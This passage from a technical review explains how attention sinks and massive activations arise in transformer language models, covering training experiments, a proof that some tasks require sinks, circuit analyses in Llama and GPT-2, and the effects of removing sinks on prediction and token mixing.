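$$\frac{\log t}{\sqrt{t}\, m^{3}}.$$

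SGD takes steps proportional to the gradient, so the growth almost stops when the gradients become tiny. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which keeps its steps roughly constant. In a simulation that trained only $m$ with gradients of this form, $m$ grew linearly under Adam and stayed small under SGD. The simulation makes the explanation plausible, but Guo and colleagues present it only as a potential mechanism. The SGD result matters more for the origin of sinks because it shows that a model can learn a sink without a residual peak.

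### The training history of OLMo-7B

To see whether a language model develops in the same way, Guo and colleagues used OLMo-7B because its developers had released copies from throughout its training. They examined it every 500 steps up to step 10,000 and at longer intervals up to step 449,000. On the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the first token and the period were both sinks in layer 24.

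Attention to these two tokens rose quickly early in training and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The value vectors of all tokens shrank at first, but those of the sinks kept shrinking between steps 10,000 and 100,000 and ended up much shorter than the rest. During the same period, the score of the first token relative to the others kept rising. The norm of its residual vector grew linearly throughout training. Tests on 128 short Wikipedia passages gave similar results, except that only the first token had an especially short value vector.

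The theorem also predicts that all ordinary tokens give the sink nearly the same score. To test this, the researchers appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the text about summer and winter. The scores that these tokens gave the two sinks varied far less than the scores they gave other words. This pattern had not been reported before, so it is better evidence for the theory than the existence of sinks, which the theory was designed to explain.

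The agreement is good but incomplete. Guo and colleagues themselves rate the evidence for logarithmic growth of the score in language models as inconclusive. The checkpoints come from a single model, and the detailed analysis covers one layer. Attention rose while value vectors shrank, but something else could have caused both. A more direct test would be to keep the first token's value vector at its usual length throughout training. If the mutual reinforcement explanation is correct, attention to the first token should then grow less.

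### Pretraining conditions in small language models

Gu and colleagues trained small language models, changing one setting at a time, to find which conditions produce sinks. Their standard model had 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained it for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens of varied text and measured the sink rate at a threshold of 0.3, without a BOS token. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened, reaching a rate of 18.18%.

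Sinks formed only if the model learned effectively. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them, but changing the batch size alone had no effect. With less training data but the same number of steps, the models overfitted and the sinks disappeared. The toy task could not have shown this effect of limited data, because Guo and colleagues generated new sequences at every step.

Weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights toward zero during training, had a less regular effect:

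| Weight decay | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (standard) | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Sinks form even without weight decay, so weight decay can't be their cause. Moderate weight decay makes them more common, and very large amounts prevent the model from learning much. The sink rate is a poor indicator of how good a model is. With a weight decay of 0.5, it was more than twice the standard rate, but the loss was slightly higher.

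Changing the training data can move the sink. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training sequence with a random one, the sink rate rose to 27.03%, as expected if a sink should be an uninformative token. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, with a rate of 14.08% against 1.98% for the first. When they randomized only the second token, the sink stayed on the first (20.99%). A lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because both tokens in the second experiment were equally random and the sink still formed mainly on one of them.

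The training objective and the attention mask also affect where sinks form. In prefix language modeling, the opening tokens can all attend to one another, and the model learns to predict only what follows them. With a prefix of five tokens, Gu and colleagues found sinks throughout the prefix. In another experiment, each token could attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens. If the window was large enough, the sink still formed on the first token of the text, not on the earliest token in each window. Being the earliest token available is therefore not enough to make a token a sink. The first token of the text can attend only to itself, which gives it an internal state unlike that of any later token.

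Guo and colleagues suggest that training data also determine whether punctuation becomes a second sink when a model processes prose. It does in Llama 2 and OLMo but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Code made up about 17% of the training data for Llama 3.1 and at most 8% for Llama 2, and delimiters carry much more meaning in code than in prose. This fits the idea that sinks form on tokens that are almost never useful. But the models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would require training otherwise identical models on different proportions of code.

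### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments show what training tends to produce, but not whether other solutions would work equally well. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that they would not for one type of task. Each token in the task is a vector with three markers, which identify it as the BOS token, a trigger or an ordinary token, followed by random content. The sequence contains one trigger, where the model has to output the average of all tokens so far except BOS. At every other position it has to output zero. Ran-Milo designed the task to resemble heads such as Gemma's apostrophe head and the Llama 2 head that responds to code.

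The main theorem concerns a single softmax head. For any required strength of the sink, there is an error small enough that a head with at most this error almost always has a sink of that strength at every non-trigger position. The argument is by contradiction:

1. The BOS token can attend only to itself and has to output zero, so its value vector must be close to zero.
2. Suppose that an ordinary token gives a substantial share of its attention to tokens other than BOS. Its output must still be close to zero. Several value vectors could cancel in a long sequence, but the head must also be accurate on short ones, where there is nothing to cancel. The value vectors of many ordinary tokens must therefore be close to zero as well.
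3. Among these tokens are pairs with clearly different content. Place one of them between BOS and a trigger, then replace it with the other. The correct average at the trigger changes.
4. The head's output barely changes because both value vectors are almost zero. (The content can still affect how much attention the trigger gives itself, but this moves the output along only one direction.) The head must therefore make a large error on at least one of the two sequences, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate.

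The proof works for any attention mechanism whose weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and in which adding a token never raises the weight of an existing one, so it does not depend on the exponential function in softmax. ReLU attention has no minimum total weight, and Ran-Milo used it to construct a head that solves the task exactly and gives BOS no attention. The head divides its scores by the number of tokens other than BOS to compute an average.

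Ran-Milo's proof is consistent with the third part of Theorem 2, in which perfect predictions are possible without a sink, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Guo and colleagues keep the combined contribution of the other tokens fixed, so one value vector can cancel it. Ran-Milo requires a head to be accurate for nearly all possible content and judges it by its largest error, which rules out this solution. The proof therefore supports the view that the gap in Theorem 2 comes from the fixed counts.

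The result is much weaker for deeper models. If the trigger is not the first token after BOS, at least one layer must almost always have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions, but it can be any layer, and a single position is enough. The experiments, on sequences of 16 tokens, agree with this. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, all four heads had strong sinks. In a model with four layers of four heads, some heads had none, and one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. Models with ReLU attention had no sinks at either size.

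The proof's setup limits what it implies about language models. In the task, BOS has a short value vector because the output there must be zero, but language models have no such requirement. The theorems also cover only layers with a single head, without a residual stream or MLP layers. An MLP layer that received both the trigger marker and the head's output could in principle cancel that output at ordinary tokens, so a full transformer might solve the task without a sink. Finally, the theorem applies only when the error is small enough, and a real head's output may never have to be that close to zero. The proof shows that a softmax head needs a sink to switch itself off completely, but a network can deal with a partly active head in other ways.

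### What changes in the layers before a sink

Training determines which sinks a model can form, but in some models the layer at which a sink appears also varies with the prompt. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) studied the layers just before a sink appears when a trained model processes a text, not earlier steps in training. They count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token an average attention of more than 0.3.

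They arranged the residual vectors of all tokens in a prompt as a matrix, subtracted the average vector, and calculated the singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary along different directions. They then compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, so that depth alone could not predict a sink. Adding summaries of the singular values to information about current attention improved predictions of whether a sink would form in the next layer, raising average precision (maximum 1) from 0.857 to 0.913. In the strictest comparison, the singular values helped to predict sinks two or three layers ahead, but not four. On 372 new prompts for Qwen3, the two-layer result was still positive but no longer statistically clear.

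Yang and Song also changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention, then measured sinks in later layers. The reported effects on sink strength were −0.008 in Qwen2.5, −0.015 in GLM-Z1 and +0.056 in GPT-OSS, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.05 against random edits of the same size. These effects are small and differ in sign, so the singular values influence later sinks but don't control them in a simple way. In Qwen2.5, the edit made queries in the next layer match the first token's key less closely.

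This work adds little about how training creates sinks, because it starts from a model that already has them, but it is relevant to the role of the very large residual vectors. In Qwen3, a sink formed at layer 3 for 10 of 50 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40. By a strict criterion, the jump to extreme activations came at layer 6 in both groups, so in the first group the sink formed three layers before the jump.

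## How massive activations make the first token attract attention

In most trained language models, a few entries of the first token's residual vector are thousands of times larger than a typical entry. These massive activations explain much of how the token attracts attention. An early layer detects the first position, and an MLP layer writes the large entries. Normalization then turns the residual vector into a nearly fixed one, and the keys that later heads compute from it match most queries. Researchers have traced this mechanism in Llama models and, with some differences, in GPT-2. However, some models have attention sinks without massive activations, so sinks can also form in other ways.

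### Size and position

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, introduced the term. They call an entry massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. Three of their models illustrate the scale:

| Model | Two largest entries | Median | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | First token, first period or line break |
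| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | First token |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | First token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

For a short text, the output of one layer of Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 entries, of which at most four are massive. The massive entries are always in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream. They appear in the second of 32 layers and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

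Massive activations also vary little between texts. Over 100 long texts, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, whereas the median activation averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

### How a model recognizes the first position

Llama models don't add position vectors to their tokens, but the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. The attention layer therefore multiplies that token's normalized residual vector by one fixed matrix, whatever text follows.

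Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested whether it matters which token comes first. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.40% and 99.93% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so later in the text. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, give one reason why the first token's attention output stands out. Suppose that all value vectors have length 1 and that the expected dot product of any two is $\alpha^2$. If a token has attention weights $p_j$, the expected squared length of its weighted average is

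$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2.$$

The sum is 1 for the first token and 0.1 for a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens. With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the expected squared lengths are 1 and 0.55. The second is smaller because averaging partly cancels the parts in which the value vectors differ.

In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, without a BOS token, the average length of the attention output fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.82 at the second and 0.59 about sixty tokens later. The gap between the first two tokens is small, so length alone would be a poor way to identify the first token. Peng and colleagues add that the first token's output has a more consistent direction because it isn't mixed with other tokens. In their visualizations, the first position is already distinct before the MLP of the second layer.

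Interventions give more direct evidence for the role of the mask. Peng and colleagues cite experiments in which Li, Jiang and others prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a sink. Increasing the variance of a token's attention output also turned it into a sink, but lengthening its residual vector alone did not.

Periods and line breaks can reach a similar state without a change to the mask. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, normalization gives these tokens unusually large vectors in early layers, so in several heads each of these tokens attends mostly to itself. Its attention output then resembles that of a first token.

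Models differ in whether the sink depends on the first token's position or on the BOS embedding. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Llama-3.1-8B, the sink rate fell from 93.69% to 89.40%, and from the third layer onward it barely changed (95.39% and 95.35%). In Mistral-7B-v0.3, it fell from 87.45% to 1.87%, so this model's sink depends on the BOS embedding. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which prevents later tokens in a long text from attending to the first token. This explanation is uncertain, because Gu and colleagues found first-token sinks in small models they trained with limited windows and without a BOS token.

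### How an MLP layer writes the large entries

In Llama 2 7B, the large entries come from the MLP of the second layer. This MLP multiplies its input $x$ by two matrices, applies a smooth function to one of the results, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for tokens with massive activations, the smooth function leaves its input almost unchanged. Each output entry is then approximately a quadratic function of $x$:

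$$y_k \approx x^\top S_k\, x,$$

where the MLP's weights determine the symmetric matrix $S_k$. In the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of this matrix is far larger than the others. If $s$ is the corresponding eigenvector, with length 1, the formula simplifies to

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta,$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream and $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$. (The last step uses the fact that $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ after normalization.) A token with a cosine of 0.9 gets an entry 81 times as large as one with a cosine of 0.1. The MLP therefore produces a huge output for the few tokens that point in the direction $s$ and very little for the rest.

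The affected dimensions share almost the same direction $s$, so their large entries appear together and in a nearly fixed ratio. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured these entries in Llama 2 7B. The two largest have a ratio of 1.69, and the next two, 802 and 477, have a ratio of 1.68, as one would expect if each pair belongs to one token.

Later layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in these dimensions, so the large entries persist. Near the end of the model, one or a few layers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

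Other kinds of layers can produce the same effect gradually, over several layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained one model with purely linear MLPs and another with only attention layers, and the largest entries reached 688 and 637 respectively. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also traces the activations to a single layer, but attributes them to the learned parameters of both the normalization and the MLP.

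### From large entries to a fixed key

Before each attention layer, Llama models rescale every residual vector to length $\sqrt{d}$:

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

In Llama 2 7B, the two large entries above give the first token's vector a length of about 3,044. The stream has 4,096 dimensions, so $\sqrt{d} = 64$. After normalization, the two entries have sizes of about 55 and 33, while an entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. The normalized vector is therefore practically zero outside those two dimensions. The model also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which this calculation leaves out.

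If $a$ and $b$ are the columns of a head's key matrix $W_K$ for dimensions 1415 and 2533, and the second entry is negative, as it usually is in this model, the first token's key is

$$k_1 \approx 55\,a - 33\,b.$$

This expression does not depend on which word comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in the same model, the residual vectors of different tokens with massive activations had cosine similarities close to 1 after the MLP had added the large entries.

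The large entries also keep this direction stable. If a later layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 30, a residual vector of length 3,044 turns by about half a degree, while one of length 30 turns by 45 degrees. Peng and colleagues get the same relationship by differentiating the normalization and use it to explain why the first token's direction changes little during training.

A fixed key attracts attention only if it matches the queries better than other keys do. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from the third layer of Llama 2 7B onward, immediately after massive activations appeared, attention concentrated on the tokens that had them. The scores for these tokens' keys were slightly positive, while most scores between ordinary tokens were negative. A slightly positive score is enough to attract attention here because attention weights depend only on the differences between scores.

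Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared a head that had a sink with one that did not. The queries were closer to the sink's key than to ordinary keys in the first head, but about equally close to both in the second. The comparison uses a two-dimensional map that distorts distances, so it illustrates the explanation but does not test it.

### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and its heads add a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the sink in the smallest version of the model depends on both. The bias contributes

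$$b_Q \cdot W_K\, x_j$$

to the score of token $j$, whichever token is attending. This term is much larger for the first token than for any other. The first layer's MLP turns the first position vector into a signal with three very large entries, and later heads have learned biases and key matrices that respond strongly to the same three dimensions.

To test each part of this explanation, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed it in 300 texts of 40 tokens, divided equally among ordinary language, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first token:

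| Change | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 |
| MLP-processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Key weights for the three large dimensions set to zero | 0.367 |
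| Key weights for three random dimensions set to zero | 0.563 |

The first token's position signal, once the MLP has processed it, is crucial for attracting attention, and the token's identity hardly matters. The query bias and the three large dimensions matter less. Removing the key weights for those dimensions leaves 65% of the attention, so other parts of the first token's residual vector must also help to attract it. Ran-Milo and colleagues say they have not identified these parts.

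Changing a single entry shows the direct effect of a massive activation more clearly. In GPT-2 small, the largest entry is in dimension 447. On a short text, scaling it up just after normalization increased attention to BOS for 99.9% of head-position pairs in layers 4 to 11, and scaling it down reduced that attention. The effect is so consistent because nearly all queries in these layers have a positive dot product with the key weights for dimension 447.

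Many models with sinks have no query bias, and others have no position encodings or no MLP layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks must arise from different circuits in different architectures. In a Llama model, for example, the queries must share a component that has the same effect as GPT-2's query bias.

### Setting the activations to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues also tested whether Llama 2 needs its massive activations. They changed the entries once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. In one condition they set the entries to zero, and in the other to their average over 100 texts. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, and mean accuracy on five benchmarks:

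| Model | Change | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The model depends on the large entries but not on their small variations between texts, so these entries act as constants. In a control experiment, setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero did no harm. This control is fairly weak, because zeroing a few entries of about 0.2 barely changes a residual vector, whereas zeroing the massive ones removes almost all of its length.

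Zeroing the massive activations also stops normalization from shrinking the first token's other entries, so its key and value vectors are built from entries of ordinary size. Some heads may then attend elsewhere, while others may still attend to the first token but receive a value vector unlike the usual one. The experiment does not measure how much damage each of these changes causes.

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on 18 models, this time with a BOS token. The damage varied enormously, as a selection of their results on WikiText shows:

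| Model | Original perplexity | Activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting the activations to their mean did little or no harm in the models tested, so the finding that they are constants generalizes well. They are not indispensable in every model, though, even within a single model family. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much removing them would harm a model, but the harm tended to be greater in models where the activations rise quickly, stay constant and fall quickly.

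The method may partly explain this pattern. In Falcon-2-11B, the activations grow in several steps across the middle layers. If they are zeroed only where they first appear, later layers may write them again, so the small increase in perplexity doesn't prove that the model works without them. Zeroing them at every layer would be a better test.

### How a bias can have almost no value vector

Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations give attention layers an implicit bias, a constant added to the output like the $b$ in $Wx + b$. They ran Llama 2 7B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and split the attention output at each token into the part from the two tokens with massive activations ("Summer" and the first period) and the part from all other tokens. The part from the two massive-activation tokens was nearly identical at every token and similar for other texts.

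The constant addition can be small, so it is consistent with the finding that sinks often have value vectors close to zero. In the small-output case of the first section's worked example, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.095, and all other tokens together contribute at most 0.1. The constant could therefore make up about half of the head's output, even though the whole output is less than a tenth as long as an ordinary value vector.

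The first token affects the output even when its value vector is zero, because its attention weight still scales the contribution of the other tokens by $1 - A_{i1}$. This factor depends on how their scores compare with $s_{i1}$. If most queries give the fixed key a similar score, $s_{i1}$ acts as a nearly constant threshold, and other tokens contribute much only if their scores are high enough relative to it. Zeroing the massive activations disturbs this threshold, so it can do great damage even where the first token adds almost nothing to the output.

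The same massive activations can produce a key that attracts attention and a short value vector because a head computes keys and values with separate matrices. In Llama 2 7B, the value vector is approximately $55\,a' - 33\,b'$, where $a'$ and $b'$ are the columns of the value matrix for the two large dimensions. If these columns are short, or if $55\,a'$ and $33\,b'$ nearly cancel, the value vector is short and the key is unaffected.

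Some heads may still add a larger constant, as broadcast sinks do. Sun, Chen and colleagues' measurements cannot show whether their models depend mainly on such additions or on the threshold. The massive activations disappeared when they trained GPT-2 with an explicit key and value bias in every head, but these biases provide both a constant addition and a threshold.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) gives another reason why a constant might do little harm. The unembedding matrix turns a token's final residual vector into scores for the next token, and it responds much more strongly to some directions than to others. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions it responds to least "dark". In Llama 2 13B, the fourth layer's MLP writes a very long vector into the BOS token's residual stream that lies almost entirely in these dark directions. If heads copied some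 of this vector to other tokens, the copied part would therefore have little direct effect on the predicted words.

To check what the dark directions do, Cancedda ran two experiments on 405 prompts. In the first, he swapped the dark parts of the residual vectors between prompts. This left BOS unchanged, because its vector is the same for every prompt, and it did not cause the sharp increase in loss that removing the dark directions had caused. In the second, he filtered only the BOS token, and the sharp increase returned. The dark directions therefore matter mainly because of what they contain at BOS.

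The loss was much less sensitive to other directions. It rose only from 2.47 to 2.74 when Cancedda removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12 but kept the dark ones.

### Sinks and massive activations apart

Since sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, it is natural to ask whether a model can have one without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time:

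| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra output normalization, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
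| Loss computed only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

The first three changes greatly reduced the activations but left many sinks in place. Normalizing each layer's output limits how much that layer can add to the residual stream, so no single MLP can write entries in the thousands. The bounded function prevents large entries from shrinking the others, which was their main benefit. The model with the bounded function still used its first token as a sink, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not identify how.

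The last two changes had the opposite effect. Training the model to predict only tokens that follow a long stretch of text left very large activations but few sinks, so massive activations are not enough to create a sink, and the queries also have to match the resulting key. Other results fit this explanation. Reducing the size of each head from 128 entries to 8 lowered the sink rate to 4.1%, presumably because a small head has less room to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. Training without weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275, but the sink rate fell to 33.8%. Making the large entries even larger changes the key very little once they dominate the normalized vector.

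Peng and colleagues provide evidence that a distinct direction can replace large entries. They reserved a small set of dimensions for the first token and set its other entries to zero before every layer. All other tokens could use only the remaining dimensions. This gave the first token its own direction without the need for large entries. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate rose from 54.11% to 71.27%, from 67.97% to 74.68% and from 33.24% to 76.38% at three learning rates, and this design suppressed extreme values most effectively of those tested.

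Standard models offer weaker evidence of the same kind. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had observed sinks in it. In Yang and Song's experiments with Qwen3, the sink sometimes formed three layers before activations jumped to extreme values. When trained with SGD, Guo and colleagues' small models learned a sink without a peak in the residual norm.

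*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) reports that in six models, attention sinks on the BOS token appear at the same depth as massive activations on that token, and attributes the sinks to those activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* questions whether massive activations are the main cause and proposes that massive activations and sinks suppress different kinds of mixing between tokens.

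These views are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes what a trained model uses from what training could have produced. Massive activations aren't necessary for sinks in general, since the retrained models developed sinks another way when their architecture restricted large values. But a finished Llama model might still lose its sinks without its massive activations, because its queries and keys developed together with them.

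## What removing the sink does to the network

Zeroing the massive activations ruins many trained models, but it also changes the first token's state in every later layer, so it is hard to tell which change does the damage. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) had earlier used a simpler intervention in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. When they deleted the first tokens from the model's memory, its predictions collapsed, and when they put a few back, the predictions recovered. They coined the term "attention sink" to explain this result. It is less certain why trained models depend on the sink, but the most developed explanation is that it keeps attention from mixing the tokens too much.

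### Deleting the first tokens from memory

While a model generates text, it caches the key and value vectors of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the text and eventually takes up too much memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens' vectors, which Xiao and colleagues call window attention, limits the cache's size, but it stops working once the text outgrows the cache and the first tokens drop out.

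They measured the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache:

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

At a perplexity of 5,158, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5,158 equally likely tokens. Keeping the book's first four tokens in the cache prevents this. Replacing them with line breaks works almost as well, so their content hardly matters. Llama-2-70B-Chat correctly answered 91.29% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a science benchmark, when it received them one at a time. When the questions came in a continuous stream, its accuracy was 0.12% with window attention and 91.37% when the cache also kept the first four tokens. A later account by MIT HAN Lab, where the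 method originated, describes models suddenly switching from coherent text to nonsense.

Xiao and colleagues also tried recomputing the key and value vectors of the recent tokens from scratch for every new token. This is slow, but the model performs well without the beginning of the text, so losing that text is not what makes the model collapse under window attention. Recomputation probably works because the oldest token in a recomputed window can attend only to itself, so it can become a new sink. With window attention, the oldest token in the cache still has the key that was computed for it in the middle of the text.

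The damage varies greatly between models, as a test on 400,000 tokens from several books shows:

| Model | No first tokens | First token | First 2 | First 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

Removing the first tokens raises loss by only 0.39 nats in Falcon-7B but by 5.86 nats in Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B is the only one of the four models that needs more than one token to recover fully. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models use several sinks if their training texts did not all begin with the same token. This may be true of Llama 2, but it does not explain why one token is enough for the other three.

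### The missing term in the softmax denominator

Xiao and colleagues trace the collapse to the denominator of softmax. When a head attends strongly to the first token, the term $\exp(s_{i1})$ makes up most of the denominator. Deleting the token removes this term, and if the other scores stay the same, their weights become

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m=2}^{i} \exp(s_{im})} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i1}}.$$

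When the first token is removed, a head that gave it a weight of 0.2 multiplies all other weights by 1.25, while a head that gave it 0.95 multiplies them by 20. The heads that had contributed least therefore change the most. In the small-output example from the first section, the maximum length of the other tokens' combined contribution rises from 0.1 to 2. When many heads in the same layer change this way, later layers receive residual vectors unlike any from training, which also changes the queries and keys those layers compute.

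Deleting a sink shifts its attention weight to other tokens, so even a sink with a value vector close to zero can be essential, as Fesser and colleagues' no-op task also showed. If the sink has a value vector of ordinary size, deleting it also removes a constant that later layers may need. The streaming experiments cannot separate these two effects, because returning the first tokens to the cache restores both their keys and their value vectors.

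### Why too much mixing could be harmful

The denominator explains why a trained model breaks without its sink, but not why training produces heads that so often contribute little. Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models need such heads to avoid over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens may become too similar to tell apart. Lee compares this to mixing paint, where a few brush strokes leave swirls of different colors but further mixing produces a single color. Residual connections slow the process because they add the average to each token's vector instead of replacing the vector.

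Barbero and colleagues distinguish two forms of collapse. In rank collapse, the vectors of all tokens come close to their average. In representational collapse, the vectors of the last two tokens become nearly identical as the text grows, if it ends in a repeated token. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, because two vectors that are both within $\Delta/2$ of the average are within $\Delta$ of each other, but the reverse does not hold. Rank collapse occurs only in simplified networks without residual connections and MLP layers, so representational collapse is the more relevant danger for language models.

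To measure mixing, they ask how strongly the final vector of token $j$ responds to a small change in the initial vector of token $i$. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, and in the notation used so far, they prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar{A}^{(1)}_{k_1 i}\, \bar{A}^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1} \cdots \bar{A}^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}}.$$

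Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The factor $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}_{km}$ adds up the weights that token $k$ gives token $m$ in all heads of layer $\ell$, plus $1/H$ for the residual connection if $k = m$. Each term of the sum is the product of these factors along one route by which the change can travel from token $i$ to token $j$.

BOS cannot attend to later tokens, so no route from a later token passes through it. Attention to BOS therefore takes weight away from every route that carries the change to other tokens. Suppose each layer has one head and every text token gives BOS a weight of $A$. In each layer, a token's attention to text tokens then totals $1 - A$, and its own residual vector adds 1. Without the factor $C^L$, the bounds for all text tokens $i$ add up to $(2 - A)^L$. With ten layers, this sum is 1,024 if BOS receives no attention and about 1.6 if it receives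 a weight of 0.95.

The sum grows exponentially with the number of layers, so sinks could matter more in deeper models. The calculation gives less support to Barbero and colleagues' claim that the bound also predicts stronger sinks for longer texts, because text length does not appear in $(2 - A)^L$. Additional tokens create more routes but also reduce the weights along them, since each head's weights still sum to 1. Barbero and colleagues also cite a separate result that attention inevitably spreads out as texts grow, which is a better argument for an effect of length.

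The bound is also only an upper limit, and the actual response may be far smaller, especially if $C^L$ is huge. Changing a token can also alter the attention weights, and the bound has no separate term for that. Finally, a smaller response is not always better. Lee describes a very small response as a sign of over-squashing, in which information from one token fails to reach another. A model has to avoid both too much mixing and too little, and the bound does not determine how much is best.

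### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by changing one word of a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and measuring how much the internal vectors of Gemma 7B changed at each layer and token. They did this with and without the BOS token. Without it, the change was much larger and spread to many more tokens. Four heads also distributed their attention more evenly over the text.

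This is good evidence that BOS limits mixing in Gemma, but weaker evidence that training produced the sink for this purpose. Any head that attends to BOS to keep its output small will start mixing tokens when BOS is removed, even if it learned to do this only because its output was unhelpful at most tokens. Gemma's apostrophe head, for instance, has nothing useful to add where there is no apostrophe. The test also compares normal Gemma with a disrupted version of itself. Comparing Gemma with a similar model trained without sinks would show whether such a model mixes too much.

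### Longer contexts and larger models

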